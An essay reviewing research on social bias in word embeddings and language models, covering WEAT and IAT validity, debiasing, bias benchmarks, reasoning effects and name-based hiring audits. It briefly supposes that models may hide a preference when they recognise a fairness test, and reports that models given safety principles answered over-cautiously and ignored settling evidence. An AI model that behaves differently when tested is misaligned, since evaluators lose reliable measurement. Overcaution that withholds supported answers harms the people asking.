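The draft also says that "bias is meaning". Narayanan concludes in the post *Language necessarily contains human biases, and so will machines* that removing bias from a model necessarily harms meaning. In a comment on the post, the computer scientist Hal Daumé objects that being male correlates with being a doctor but isn't part of what "doctor" means. Daumé adds that if "meaning" covers all of a word's associations, then "bias is meaning" is true by definition, and no experiment could have shown it.

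Bryson replies, "Maybe it's going too far to say that all bias is meaning." But Bryson keeps the definition that Daumé had questioned, that the meaning of a term is exactly what people expect about its use.

Ordinary usage favours Daumé. "The bachelor phoned his wife" is a contradiction, but "the doctor finished her shift" is not. People can disagree about how many doctors are women while agreeing on what "doctor" means, and the word would keep its meaning if the proportion changed.

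Another commenter defends the draft by citing the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that we can't separate what is true because of language from what is true because of the world. For instance, it is hard to say whether "whales are mammals" is part of the meaning of "whale" or a discovery about whales. If the two can't be separated, Daumé can't treat gender as a fact about the world rather than part of a word's meaning. However, a distinction can be blurred and still have clear cases, and "bachelors are unmarried" is much more plausible as part of a word's meaning than "doctors are men".

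Researchers can test the claim that removing bias harms meaning, so the claim doesn't depend on a definition. They can remove a stereotype from an embedding and check whether the embedding still represents other relations between words correctly.

### Language or a particular collection of text?

Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, carried out such a test while trying to find out which documents give an embedding its bias. They defined the contribution of a document p as

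bias after training on all documents − bias after training on all documents except p

Training a new embedding for every document would take far too long, so they estimated each contribution from how the document's word counts affect the embedding. They then removed sets of documents, retrained, and found that their estimates had predicted the results very well.

In a word embedding trained on 20 years of articles from *The New York Times*, the association of men with science and women with the arts had an effect size of 1.14. Removing the 1,000 articles that contributed most to it, 0.07% of the total, reversed the association. Removing the top 10,000, less than 1% of the total, also reduced the effect in word2vec, another type of embedding, from 1.35 to 0.11. Removing articles at random made no significant difference.

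The embeddings solved analogies such as "Madrid is to Spain as Paris is to France" as well as before. This counts against the claim that removing a prejudice must harm meaning. It isn't conclusive, because the original GloVe embedding got only about 54% of the analogies right, and subtler damage might not affect the analogies. Brunet and colleagues also targeted one association at a time, while the draft was about the whole range of biases in a language.

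The articles that strengthened the association were mostly about male scientists and engineers, and several were obituaries. Another listed 60 new members of an academy of sciences, almost all of them men. An article about unequal pay and recognition for women in astronomy was among those that weakened the association most. One reader of Narayanan's post had worried that a text complaining about the link between men and programming would strengthen it. The astronomy article had the opposite effect. An embedding depends on which words appear together, not on what a writer says about them, and the article presumably weakened the association by putting words for women near words for science.

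The figure of 0.07% needs some caution because many of the most influential articles contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their sets. A few articles can move a rare word's vector a long way and so change the average. The reversal is partly due to this weakness in WEAT, and it doesn't show that 1,000 articles contained nearly all of the newspaper's stereotypes about science.

Still, the newspaper without those articles is written in the same English, which suggests that the stereotype is in what people have written in English rather than in the language itself. Translation from Turkish supports the same conclusion. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she", but Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found that Google Translate turned "O bir doktor" into "He is a doctor" and the matching sentence about a nurse into "She is a nurse". The program must have got the gender from somewhere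 other than Turkish grammar. Across the 50 occupations, its choice of pronoun matched the gender associations in the embeddings almost perfectly.

Associations can also differ between groups. In the first experiments with the IAT, Korean Americans found Korean names more pleasant than Japanese ones, and Japanese Americans found the reverse. Embeddings trained on each group's writing might differ in the same way, but Bryson's team couldn't check this because they couldn't tell which web pages each group had written.

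The problem extends beyond one collection and one language. The draft reports similar results from embeddings trained on Google News, and Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, cite a study by Lewis and Lupyan that found gender stereotypes in 25 languages. Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research, quoted in Princeton Engineering's *Biased bots*, says that methods trained on data from a biased society "will likely reproduce these biases". The evidence suggests that a large, unfiltered collection of text will usually, though not necessarily, carry the prejudices of the people who wrote it.

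The same reasoning applies to children. The draft proposes that researchers should rule out simple transmission through language before turning to more complicated explanations of human prejudice. Bryson says the team showed only that children *could* learn prejudice this way, not that they do. Even this may be too strong, because a child hears about 60 million words by the age of five, by the highest estimate mentioned earlier, and GloVe had processed 14,000 times as many.

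### Should engineers leave the representation alone?

If a machine learns prejudices from text, engineers can try to remove them from its representation of language or to control what it does with that representation. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues recommend control, and are sceptical of "debiasing", which alters the embeddings, because it gives a system a less complete picture of the world. Prejudice can also return through proxies, and what a society counts as prejudice keeps changing. For example, they replicated a finding that people view mental illness less favourably than physical illness, and asked who should decide whether this is a prejudice that needs correcting.

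Bryson (2016), in *Should we let someone use AI to delete human bias?*, also raises a political worry. People absorb the language around them, so machines with altered associations might gradually change how people talk and think. Bryson asks whether technology companies should set such norms, and whether the law should regulate them.

Their model for a better system is a person who has picked up a stereotype but decides not to act on it. Bryson compares this with text prediction on a phone, which learns from what people usually type but never completes certain offensive words, because programmers have separately excluded them. Bryson's *FAQ for our Semantics paper* (2017) gives the example of a sentence about how the typical programmer ties "his" tie. An explicit rule could change "his" to "their", and anyone could inspect the rule. Someone still has to choose the rules, so Bryson's political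 worry remains, but people can read and dispute a rule more easily than an adjustment to millions of numbers.

The example also shows that such a rule may achieve little. The corrected sentence still implies that the typical programmer wears a tie. A filter can replace a pronoun without changing the assumption that led to it, which is that the programmer is a man.

In some uses of an embedding, there is nothing to filter. The draft describes a simple program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is. A review that mentions a European American name would tend to get a higher rating than an identical review with an African American name, although neither contains an offensive word. Engineers could require the rating to stay the same when they swap the names. But, as the draft points out, other words may also carry information about race. A rule that covered all of them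 would amount to changing the representation.

The argument that nothing in the data marks prejudices as such is also weaker for language models than for embeddings. People often write about prejudice, in sentences such as "it is a harmful stereotype that women are bad at mathematics". An embedding records only that "women" occurred near "mathematics". A language model can use the whole sentence to learn that people condemn the association. It can therefore learn which associations are controversial, although it can't establish from the text that those people are right.

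Developers now follow something like the draft's advice. They pretrain a model on text that contains stereotypes, then train it further to behave acceptably. Apsel and Jones describe work by Bai and colleagues that shows a limit of this approach. Models that showed little bias when asked directly still linked groups with stereotypes in an indirect task modelled on the IAT. The further training had changed the models' answers to direct questions more than the associations that affect their answers to indirect ones.

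### Does reasoning step by step reduce stereotyped answers?

Bryson suggests that human intelligence may combine an implicit system that learns regularities with an explicit one that people use to negotiate new norms. If a chain of thought serves the same function as the explicit system, it should make a model's answers less stereotyped. But a chain of thought can also contain an argument based on a stereotype. *Evaluating Social Biases in LLM Reasoning* (Wu, Tao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a Muslim and a Mormon both run from the scene shortly before a bomb explodes. Asked who probably planted it, a small reasoning model first wrote that the story didn't identify the bomber, then brought up extremist groups and chose the Muslim.

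Apsel and Jones tested the more hopeful prediction on 15 stereotypes with the task that Bai and colleagues had designed. In one version, the model gets a list of words about careers and families and has to write a name, such as Ben or Julia, next to each. The score is

share of career words given a man's name + share of family words given a woman's name − 1

A score of 1 means every choice fits the stereotype, and 0 means no overall preference. Each model did the task 50 times per stereotype, with and without reasoning.

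| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, o3) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

For Claude, the share of choices that fitted the stereotype fell from about 79% to 59%. The changes for Gemini and Llama were not statistically significant. Claude's fall is more informative than the other large fall, OpenAI's, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same Claude model. For OpenAI, they had to compare two different models, which may differ in other ways.

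They then repeated the experiment with words that are neutral in themselves but usually appear near positive or negative ones. "Restore" tends to appear with words like "peace", and "cause" with words like "damage". Reasoning did not significantly change these associations in any of the models. If reasoning simply weakened a model's reliance on word statistics, it should have weakened these associations too. Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings in values that the models learned in later training, which cover race and gender but not words like "cause". The pattern among the stereotypes fits this explanation. Reasoning had the largest effect on the association between race and guilt, a notorious stereotype, and the smallest on skin tone, where words such as "dark" and "light" have many uses unrelated to skin.

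This supports Bryson's account for some models. But Apsel and Jones acknowledge that a model may score lower on this task and still show the same bias elsewhere. Newer models have since replaced all the ones they tested, so the size of the effect in the newest models is unknown.

The results are less encouraging when a model has to answer questions about people. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, gave five open models questions from four collections that test for gender stereotypes. Each question offered a stereotyped answer, its opposite, and some form of "unknown", which was always correct because the question didn't give enough information. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after they added "Let's think step by step".

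| Model | BBQ | SocioEconomicQA | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 43 → 76 | 22 → 31 | 32 → 40 | 46 → 48 |
| Mistral-7B | 64 → 95 | 65 → 79 | 60 → 60 | 69 → 83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 97 | 95 → 93 | 82 → 75 | 71 → 74 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 → 100 | 97 → 93 | 78 → 69 | 92 → 90 |
| QwQ | 97 → 99 | 85 → 68 | 64 → 64 | 78 → 77 |

The two models that had most often picked a person gained the most. The models that already tended to answer "unknown" gained little, and the extra steps sometimes led them to choose a person instead. QwQ, the only one of the five built for reasoning, lost 17 points on one collection.

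Pearman and colleagues also classified more than 27,000 chains of thought. Chains that ended in a biased answer were about as logically coherent as chains that ended in "unknown". Coherent reasoning can still lead to a biased answer if one of its premises is a stereotype.

The researchers conclude from probes that gender bias remains in the models' internal activity even when the answers improve. The evidence for this is weaker, because they trained the probes to predict which answer the model would choose. A successful probe therefore shows that the activity contains information about the coming answer, which it would whether the model chose because of a stereotype or for some other reason.

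When "unknown" is always correct, a model can also get full marks by always giving that answer. BBQ, the best known of the four collections, guards against this with a second version of each question that adds the missing information, making "unknown" wrong. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026), the base model without special instructions answered 26% of the ambiguous questions and 87% of the clear ones correctly. With a set of safety principles in its prompt, it got 92% of the ambiguous questions right but only 49% of the clear ones. A version trained to reflect on principles scored 98% and 11% when given deliberately harmful ones. The models given principles were more cautious, but they were also ignoring evidence that settled the question.

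Wu and colleagues used both versions of BBQ to compare two small models trained to reason like DeepSeek-R1 with ordinary models of the same size.

| | Ambiguous questions | Clear questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion weights: ordinary → reasoning | 82% → 90% | 79% → 95% |
| Qwen, 32 billion weights: ordinary → reasoning | 93% → 95% | 93% → 97% |

Accuracy rose on both versions, so the reasoning models weren't just answering "unknown" more often. Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude from a separate bias score that reasoning often amplifies stereotypes. That score is hard to interpret, because their formula makes a higher value better for ambiguous questions but their discussion treats it as worse. The accuracy figures are a safer guide. Every stereotyped answer to an ambiguous question is an error, so the Llama models gave stereotyped answers to at most 18% of these questions without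 reasoning and at most 10% with it. But on ambiguous questions about age, the larger reasoning model was wrong 23% of the time, compared with 13% for its ordinary counterpart.

They also had GPT-4o rate each step of the reasoning for bias, and gave selected chains of thought to the ordinary models. The ordinary models did better when the researchers removed the biased steps. This shows that a stereotype in a chain of thought can mislead a model that reads it, but not that it misled the model that wrote it, which may have reached its answer before writing the step.

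## Do tests of bias measure what they claim to measure?

In that comparison, the reasoning models looked less biased than the ordinary models when judged by accuracy, but more biased on a separate score. Such conflicts are common because every bias score depends on three assumptions. The first is about the *construct*, which is what the researcher wants to measure, such as a stereotype about women or unfair treatment of them. The second is about the baseline, the score an unbiased person or machine would get. The third is that the score has some link to behaviour, since otherwise there is little reason to act on it.

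*BiAxisBias* (2026) points out that *construct validity* concerns what a score means, not just whether the test gives the same score twice. A bathroom scale can give the same reading every morning without measuring height.

### Three baselines for one occupation

In a hypothetical country, 80% of librarians are women. A language model writes 100 stories about a librarian, and the librarian is a woman in 70 of them.

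- If the baseline is equal association, an unbiased model would write about 50 women, so this one is biased towards women.
- If the baseline is current employment, an unbiased model would write about 80 women, so this one is biased towards men.
- If the baseline is equal treatment of individuals, the stories don't settle the matter. We have to see how the model treats actual applicants.

Suppose a model screens applications for library jobs from 100 women, 50 of them qualified, and 100 men, 30 of them qualified. It accepts 40 of the qualified women, 24 of the qualified men and no one else. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (Bansal, 2022) lists definitions of fairness that give different results in this case. The model fails *demographic parity*, which requires the same acceptance rate for both sexes, because it accepts 40% of the women and 24% of the men. It meets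 *equality of opportunity*, which requires the same acceptance rate among qualified applicants, because it accepts 80% of the qualified applicants of each sex.

The same model can count as biased towards women, biased towards men or unbiased, depending on which norm it is judged by, even though nobody disputes its scores. If a bias is a departure from a norm, as Kelly holds, a score can't show bias until someone specifies the norm. Bansal remarks that the choice between definitions of fairness is often political.

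### What the Implicit Association Test records

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) records how much faster people sort words or pictures with one pairing of categories than with another. Researchers infer attitudes from that difference and use it to predict discrimination, but the test measures neither directly.

Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims About the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, rejects claims about both what the Implicit Association Test measures and what it predicts. The test's creators once described it as a window into a part of the mind that direct questions can't reveal, but later said that it measures the strength of associations among concepts. Schimmack compares this with saying that a thermometer measures the expansion of mercury, which is true but leaves out what a thermometer is for.

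In the data that Schimmack cites, IAT scores agree better with what people say about themselves than with other indirect tests, the opposite of what we would expect if the IAT measured a hidden attitude. Scores on the race IAT correlated 0.31 with self-ratings and 0.24 with evaluative priming, another test based on reaction times. For self-esteem, the correlations were 0.13 and 0.02. Schimmack concludes that the IAT mostly measures what a questionnaire measures, with more error. In a study that followed more than 3,000 medical students for six years, students' race scores on different occasions correlated only about 0.4. The correlation was no lower over six years than over shorter periods, which suggests a stable attitude measured with a lot of noise.

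On behaviour, both sides cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Kurdi and colleagues. By Schimmack's reading, it implies that even a perfectly reliable IAT would explain only about 2% of the variation in behaviour beyond what self-reports explain. That corresponds to a correlation of

√0.02 ≈ 0.14

Suppose that half of a large group score high on the test, and that half of the group make some unfavourable decision. With a correlation of 0.14, about 57% of the high scorers and 43% of the low scorers would make it. Over thousands of decisions this gap could do a lot of harm. *Eliminating Explicit and Implicit Biases in Health Care* attributes this reply to Greenwald, the test's main inventor. But the score would predict any one person's decision very poorly, and the same review says that the test isn't useful for labelling individuals as racist or sexist. Schimmack thinks that even this correlation,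 which explains about 2% of the variance, is too high an estimate, partly because the meta-analysis didn't correct for journals' preference for positive results.

*A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* (Axt, Buttrick and Feng, 2023) compared the IAT with three other indirect tests, using more than 120,000 volunteers and 250 outcomes. The best predictor was an IAT variant that times reactions to the stigmatised group alone. However, all the outcomes were self-reports, such as support for a policy or how people expected to react to someone. Psychologists value indirect tests for detecting what people don't report, so predicting self-reports is weak evidence that the tests are useful.

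*Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes* provides better evidence for the IAT. White Americans took one IAT about race and another about Black people's natural hairstyles, and could then express support for a Black woman who had sued a company for hair discrimination. Each IAT helped predict their support, even after the researchers controlled for the other IAT and self-reports. So the test can improve predictions when its topic closely matches the behaviour, but this doesn't show that it reveals who will discriminate.

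### What a p-value over words means

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) has no participants, so its p-value means something different from one in a study using the Implicit Association Test. In such a study, a small p-value indicates that the result is unlikely to be an accident of which people took part, so it supports a conclusion about people who didn't. Lauscher and Glavaš (2019) explain in *Are We Consistently Biased?* that a small p-value in the WEAT means only that few other ways of dividing the same target words into two groups separate them as well as the original division. It doesn't show that other writers, other text or a second embedding from the same text would give a similar result.

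The p-value also depends on how many words the researcher picks. There are only six ways to divide two flower names and two insect names into a first and a second pair, so even a perfect separation would arise by chance one time in six. Sixteen words can be divided into two sets of eight in 12,870 ways, so a perfect separation has a p-value below 0.0001. The longer list makes the result look far more certain, although the associations may be no stronger.

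The effect size can change a good deal with a single word. In the earlier example, flowers with scores of 0.30 and 0.20 and insects with scores of −0.10 and 0.00 gave an effect size of 1.90. If we replace the second insect with "butterfly" and it scores 0.25, the effect size becomes

(0.25 − 0.075) / 0.156 ≈ 1.12

Both lists contain only insects, and the test doesn't determine which list is right. Rare words make this problem worse, as they did in Brunet and colleagues' work on *The New York Times*.

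### Different methods, texts and languages

Lauscher and Glavaš varied one thing at a time, starting with the method used to train embeddings on English Wikipedia. With GloVe, the method behind the original WEAT results, African American names were closer to unpleasant words in all three tests, with effect sizes from 1.16 to 1.40. With two other methods, CBOW and fastText, the effects were slightly negative and not significant. The text was the same each time, so the effect size depends on the method as well as the text, and we can't use it alone to judge how prejudiced the text is. The association of men's names with careers was more robust, with effect sizes from 1.75 to 1.83 across all three methods.

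The kind of text mattered too. Lauscher and Glavaš found less bias in tweets than in Wikipedia, the opposite of what they had expected. With GloVe, the association between men and mathematics was 1.2 in Wikipedia and −0.2 in tweets.

They then translated the test words and used fastText embeddings from Wikipedia in seven languages. A positive number in the table means that careers, mathematics or science lay closer to the male words or names.

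| | English | German | Spanish | Italian | Croatian | Russian | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careers, not family | 1.83 | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.72 | 1.83 | 1.87 | 1.85 |
| Mathematics, not arts | 1.30 | 0.46 | 1.47 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.59 | −0.88 |
| Science, not arts | 1.30 | 0.05 | 1.16 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 1.72 |

Lauscher and Glavaš infer from the low German scores that German texts are less biased. But the scores could also reflect the translation of the word list, since changing one word can change the result. The Turkish figures are also hard to interpret. If they measured a general belief about women and technical subjects, we would expect the results for mathematics and science to point in the same direction, but they point in opposite directions.

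The top row is consistent, but Lauscher and Glavaš didn't translate the first names, so its Turkish score reflects how Turkish Wikipedia uses names such as Paul and Lisa. Many of the people with those names there are presumably foreigners. The row is good evidence that the association is widespread in encyclopedias, but weaker evidence about how Turkish speakers think of Turkish women.

### Removing bias from an embedding

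Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, proposed a way to remove gender stereotypes. They took the title from an analogy that an embedding trained on Google News had completed. They didn't count every link with gender as a bias. "Brother" ought to be closer to "man" than to "woman", but "nurse" is neutral by definition and should be equally close to both. Their method has three steps:

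1. Take pairs such as "he" and "she", and find the direction in which the two members of a pair typically differ.
2. For each neutral word, subtract the part of its embedding that lies along this direction.
3. Rescale what remains to a length of 1.

Suppose an embedding has just two numbers per word, and the first represents gender. If "nurse" is (−0.6, 0.8), the second step changes it to (0, 0.8) and the third to (0, 1), so the word no longer leans toward either gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues report that their methods greatly reduced gender bias, and that the embedding could still group related words and solve analogies.

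In 2019 Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that removing the gender direction from word embeddings left much of the gender information in place. Words that had been associated with women remained close to one another, so a program could still work out a word's earlier association from its neighbours. An embedding has hundreds of numbers for each word, and subtracting one direction leaves most of the similarity between, say, "nurse" and "hairdresser".

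Bolukbasi and colleagues had foreseen part of this problem. They noticed that "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", presumably because "receptionist" and "softball" are both associated with women. Their method weakened such indirect links. Before they applied it, the occupations at the softball end of the scale included receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Afterwards, infielder and major leaguer were among their replacements. Some of the remaining similarity may be harmless, since nurses and receptionists often work in the same clinics, but a program that uses the embedding could still treat the words alike because of gender.

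Karve, Ungar and Sedoc (2019), in *Conceptor Debiasing of Word Representations Evaluated on WEAT*, tested the same method with the WEAT. The table shows effect sizes before and after the removal, with pronouns and similar words defining the gender direction.

| Embedding | Men with careers, women with family | Men with mathematics, women with arts |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 1.78 → 1.24 | 1.09 → −0.53 |
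| word2vec | 1.81 → 1.55 | 1.00 → −1.09 |
| fastText | 1.67 → 1.45 | 1.19 → 0.18 |

The removal left most of one stereotype in place and, in two of the embeddings, reversed the other. Karve and colleagues were promoting a rival method, which did better on careers and family, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses. Still, the figures show why a researcher shouldn't judge a removal only by the measure that guided it, because a test with other words can find a large effect even when every neutral word lies exactly halfway between "he" and "she".

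Another weakness of the measure that Bolukbasi and colleagues used is that it depends on the embedding's size, meaning how many numbers represent each word. The measure averages how closely neutral words line up with the gender direction, ignoring which way they lean. For 327 occupations in the Google News embedding, the average was 0.08. Mirzaev, Schulte and colleagues (2019), in *Considerations for the Interpretation of Bias Measures of Word Embeddings*, trained embeddings of different sizes on the same sample of Wikipedia and found that the average shrank as the size increased. Words picked at random are also less similar to one another in larger embeddings, so the fall probably reflects geometry rather than less bias. An engineer could therefore improve the score just by enlarging the embedding. The order of the occupations was fairly stable in the larger embeddings, so the measure is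 better for ranking words within one embedding than for comparing embeddings.

### From embeddings to benchmarks

People worry about bias in embeddings largely because other programs use them. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues therefore compared bias scores for embeddings with the behaviour of programs built on them, across hundreds of trained models. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) reports that they found no reliable correlation across settings. This makes sense because a program gets further training on its own task, in which it may learn to ignore an association or rely on it more. An engineer who lowers an embedding's WEAT score therefore can't assume that the finished program will treat people more fairly.

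Benchmarks for language models test what a model writes or which text it rates as more likely, so they come closer to behaviour. Two popular benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, test whether a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to a less stereotyped one. Many such tests do not make clear what they are meant to measure. In 2020, Blodgett and colleagues criticised research on language processing for using the word "bias" without specifying the harm, the people it affects or the values that make it a harm. A model that describes nurses as women and a model that rejects male nurses might then both be called biased.

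Individual questions can be faulty too. In 2021, Blodgett and other colleagues examined four benchmarks, including these two, and found many ambiguities and unstated assumptions. An item might, for example, compare "My French neighbour is rude" with "My Liechtensteiner neighbour is rude". A model would probably rate the first sentence as more likely because "French" is a much more common word, so a benchmark that counted this as prejudice against the French would be measuring word frequency.

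### Models that pass direct questions

By 2024 the leading models did well on most of these benchmarks. GPT-4, for example, correctly answered "not enough information" to 98% of the ambiguous questions in BBQ. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, suspected that the tests were too direct. They gave GPT-4 and seven other models the indirect task that Apsel and Jones later used, in which a model pairs each word on a list with one of two groups. On average the models made stereotyped pairings for 19 of 21 stereotypes. Bai and colleagues call these biases "implicit" only because the measurement is indirect, and they don't claim that anything in the model is unconscious.

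In one answer, GPT-4 paired eight pleasant words with "white" and eight unpleasant ones with "black". Some of this apparent extreme racism could come from the old associations of black and white as colours, as in "black mood". The bias was smaller when the test used African and European names instead, and there was none with Asian and Hispanic names. The test therefore seems to measure both racial bias and the connotations of the words "black" and "white".

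Bai and colleagues also tested the models' decisions for bias. In one task, GPT-4 wrote profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, and then chose which of them should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. Across the models, decisions showed bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though less strongly than the word pairings did. GPT-4 was less biased when it considered one person at a time and answered yes or no.

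To find out whether associations predict decisions, they had GPT-4 do both tasks in a single prompt. For each one-point rise in the association score, the odds of a biased decision were 2.68 times as high. If the chance was 50% at a score of 0, it would be

2.68 / (1 + 2.68) ≈ 73%

at a score of 1. This is a substantial link, but the design favours it. GPT-4 had just written out its pairings when it made the decision, and the decision used the same kinds of words. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the similarity of the tasks may limit how well the result applies to real life.

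### Prejudice about dialect

An earlier study, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), tested 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, without naming any group. It gave them tweets in African American English and in standard American English. One tweet began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its standard equivalent began "I am so happy". The study then compared the probabilities of words that could complete a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be".

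When GPT-4 described African Americans directly, its top adjectives included "passionate", "intelligent" and "ambitious". For speakers of African American English, the list included "suspicious", "aggressive" and "ignorant". The models also matched these speakers with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of dialect speakers and 62.1% of other defendants. When the defendant was guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty for 27.7% of dialect speakers and 22.8% of the others.

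Training on human feedback seems to have changed only the direct answers. GPT-3.5, which had this training, described African Americans much more favourably than GPT-3, which didn't, but the two hardly differed in their responses to dialect. A developer who tested only direct answers would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

These models are now several generations old, and courts don't decide cases on the grammar of a single tweet, so the study is better evidence that tests can miss bias than of how a current model would judge a defendant. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general dislike of dialects or of non-standard grammar could explain the results, and concluded that neither could. But *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports prejudice in another language, so African American English isn't the only dialect that triggers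 it.

The gap between direct and indirect tests has since narrowed for some models. In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), questions refer to groups either by name or through typical characteristics. All eight models with downloadable weights were more biased on ambiguous questions when the reference was indirect. Three closed commercial models showed almost no bias with either type of reference. The scores don't show whether these models' developers have reduced the prejudice itself or whether the training now covers this type of question too.

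A model's statements about itself are a poor substitute for either kind of test. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that models which expressed strong intentions to avoid bias gave more stereotyped responses on an indirect test. It also found that questions about a specific behaviour predict that behaviour better than a general personality questionnaire, much as the IAT was a better predictor when its topic matched the outcome.

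### Do associations predict decisions?

Abdullah X tested this directly in eight models, using Chilean surnames, some typical of the elite and others common throughout society. In the association test, a model divided 100 points between more and less prestigious schools or universities for someone with a given surname. In the decision test, it scored detailed profiles of applicants for jobs, university places, fellowships or legal aid. Each profile appeared with an elite surname, with a common one and with none.

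Seven of the eight models clearly associated elite surnames with higher status. The gap was 62 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash. All eight gave elite surnames more points than equally unfamiliar non-elite ones, so rarity can't explain the result. Yet the surnames made almost no difference to decisions. For five models, including Gemini, Abdullah X could rule out an effect larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. The results for the other three were less precise, and none showed a clear advantage for elite surnames.

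Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.20, but with so few models the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. A strong correlation was also unlikely because the decisions varied so little. Gemini had the largest association of all and still treated the applicants alike, which is stronger evidence that a stereotyped association is not enough to produce biased decisions.

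Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on decisions about hiring, lending and emergency care. Following Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment, they made 40,726 requests with applications that differed only in the name. The models rated each application, gave a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four candidates. An earlier study of charitable aid had found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them but penalised some of these applicants when ranking them. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal. None of their 36 comparisons between groups was significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

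They also worked out how large an effect they could have missed. In hiring, they could rule out a penalty in the rankings as large as the one in the aid study. In lending and emergency care, the rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty that large. The results therefore don't show that the models are fair, and they don't cover prejudice triggered by cues other than names, such as dialect.

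The details of the test sometimes mattered as much as the applicants' race. The candidate listed first gained about a tenth of a place in the rankings, at least as much as any group gained or lost. When four identical applications carried names typical of different races, the models always ranked them equal. Their responses usually described these requests as tests of fairness, which could have led the models to hide a preference, but they also ranked candidates equal when the only difference was a hobby. Equal ranks are the right answer for identical applications, so they don't show whether the models have hidden preferences.

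To get round this, Vohra and Ravikiran disguised some of the tests by mixing strong and weak applications. The models mentioned fairness or bias 2% of the time when asked in an open question what these requests were for, but picked a fairness test 70% of the time when given a list of answers. They picked it just as often for rankings that involved no difference in race, so the list was probably suggesting the answer.

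These results seem to contradict those of Bai and Hofmann and their colleagues, but the tasks were very different. Julia and Ben had no relevant qualifications, and the model had to give each of them a different workshop. The only information about the defendants was their dialect. The applicants in the two newer studies came with detailed records, and the models could treat them equally. A stereotype may influence a decision mainly when there is little else to go on, as with the ambiguous questions in BBQ. Alternatively, the newer models may be less prejudiced. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving one model the same names or dialects while adding evidence about each applicant. If lack of evidence is the cause, the bias should shrink as they add more.

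Tests for known stereotypes could also miss a bias that a model acquires in use. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration* that this can happen. For example, a model that assigns workers to jobs might keep choosing one group after a few of its members succeed early, without giving the others a chance to do as well, and no association test done beforehand would detect this.

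### Which measures support which claims?

| Measure | Claim that it can support | Claim that needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| IAT | Groups of people differ in how fast they make certain pairings | This person will discriminate |
| WEAT | These sets of words separate in this embedding | This language, or a program that uses the embedding, is prejudiced |
| Direct questions to a model | The model avoids stereotyped answers to such questions | The model has no stereotyped associations |
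| Word pairing by a model | The model makes stereotyped pairings when the task is to pair words | The model treats people unequally |
| Decisions about matched applicants | The model treats these groups equally or unequally in this task | It will do the same with other tasks, cues or formats |

A library that wants a model to screen job applications should therefore test it on matched applications, in the format the library will use. A publisher of children's books would learn more by counting the women in the model's stories about librarians. No test can determine whether the right number is 50, 80 or something else, so the publisher would still have to decide that.
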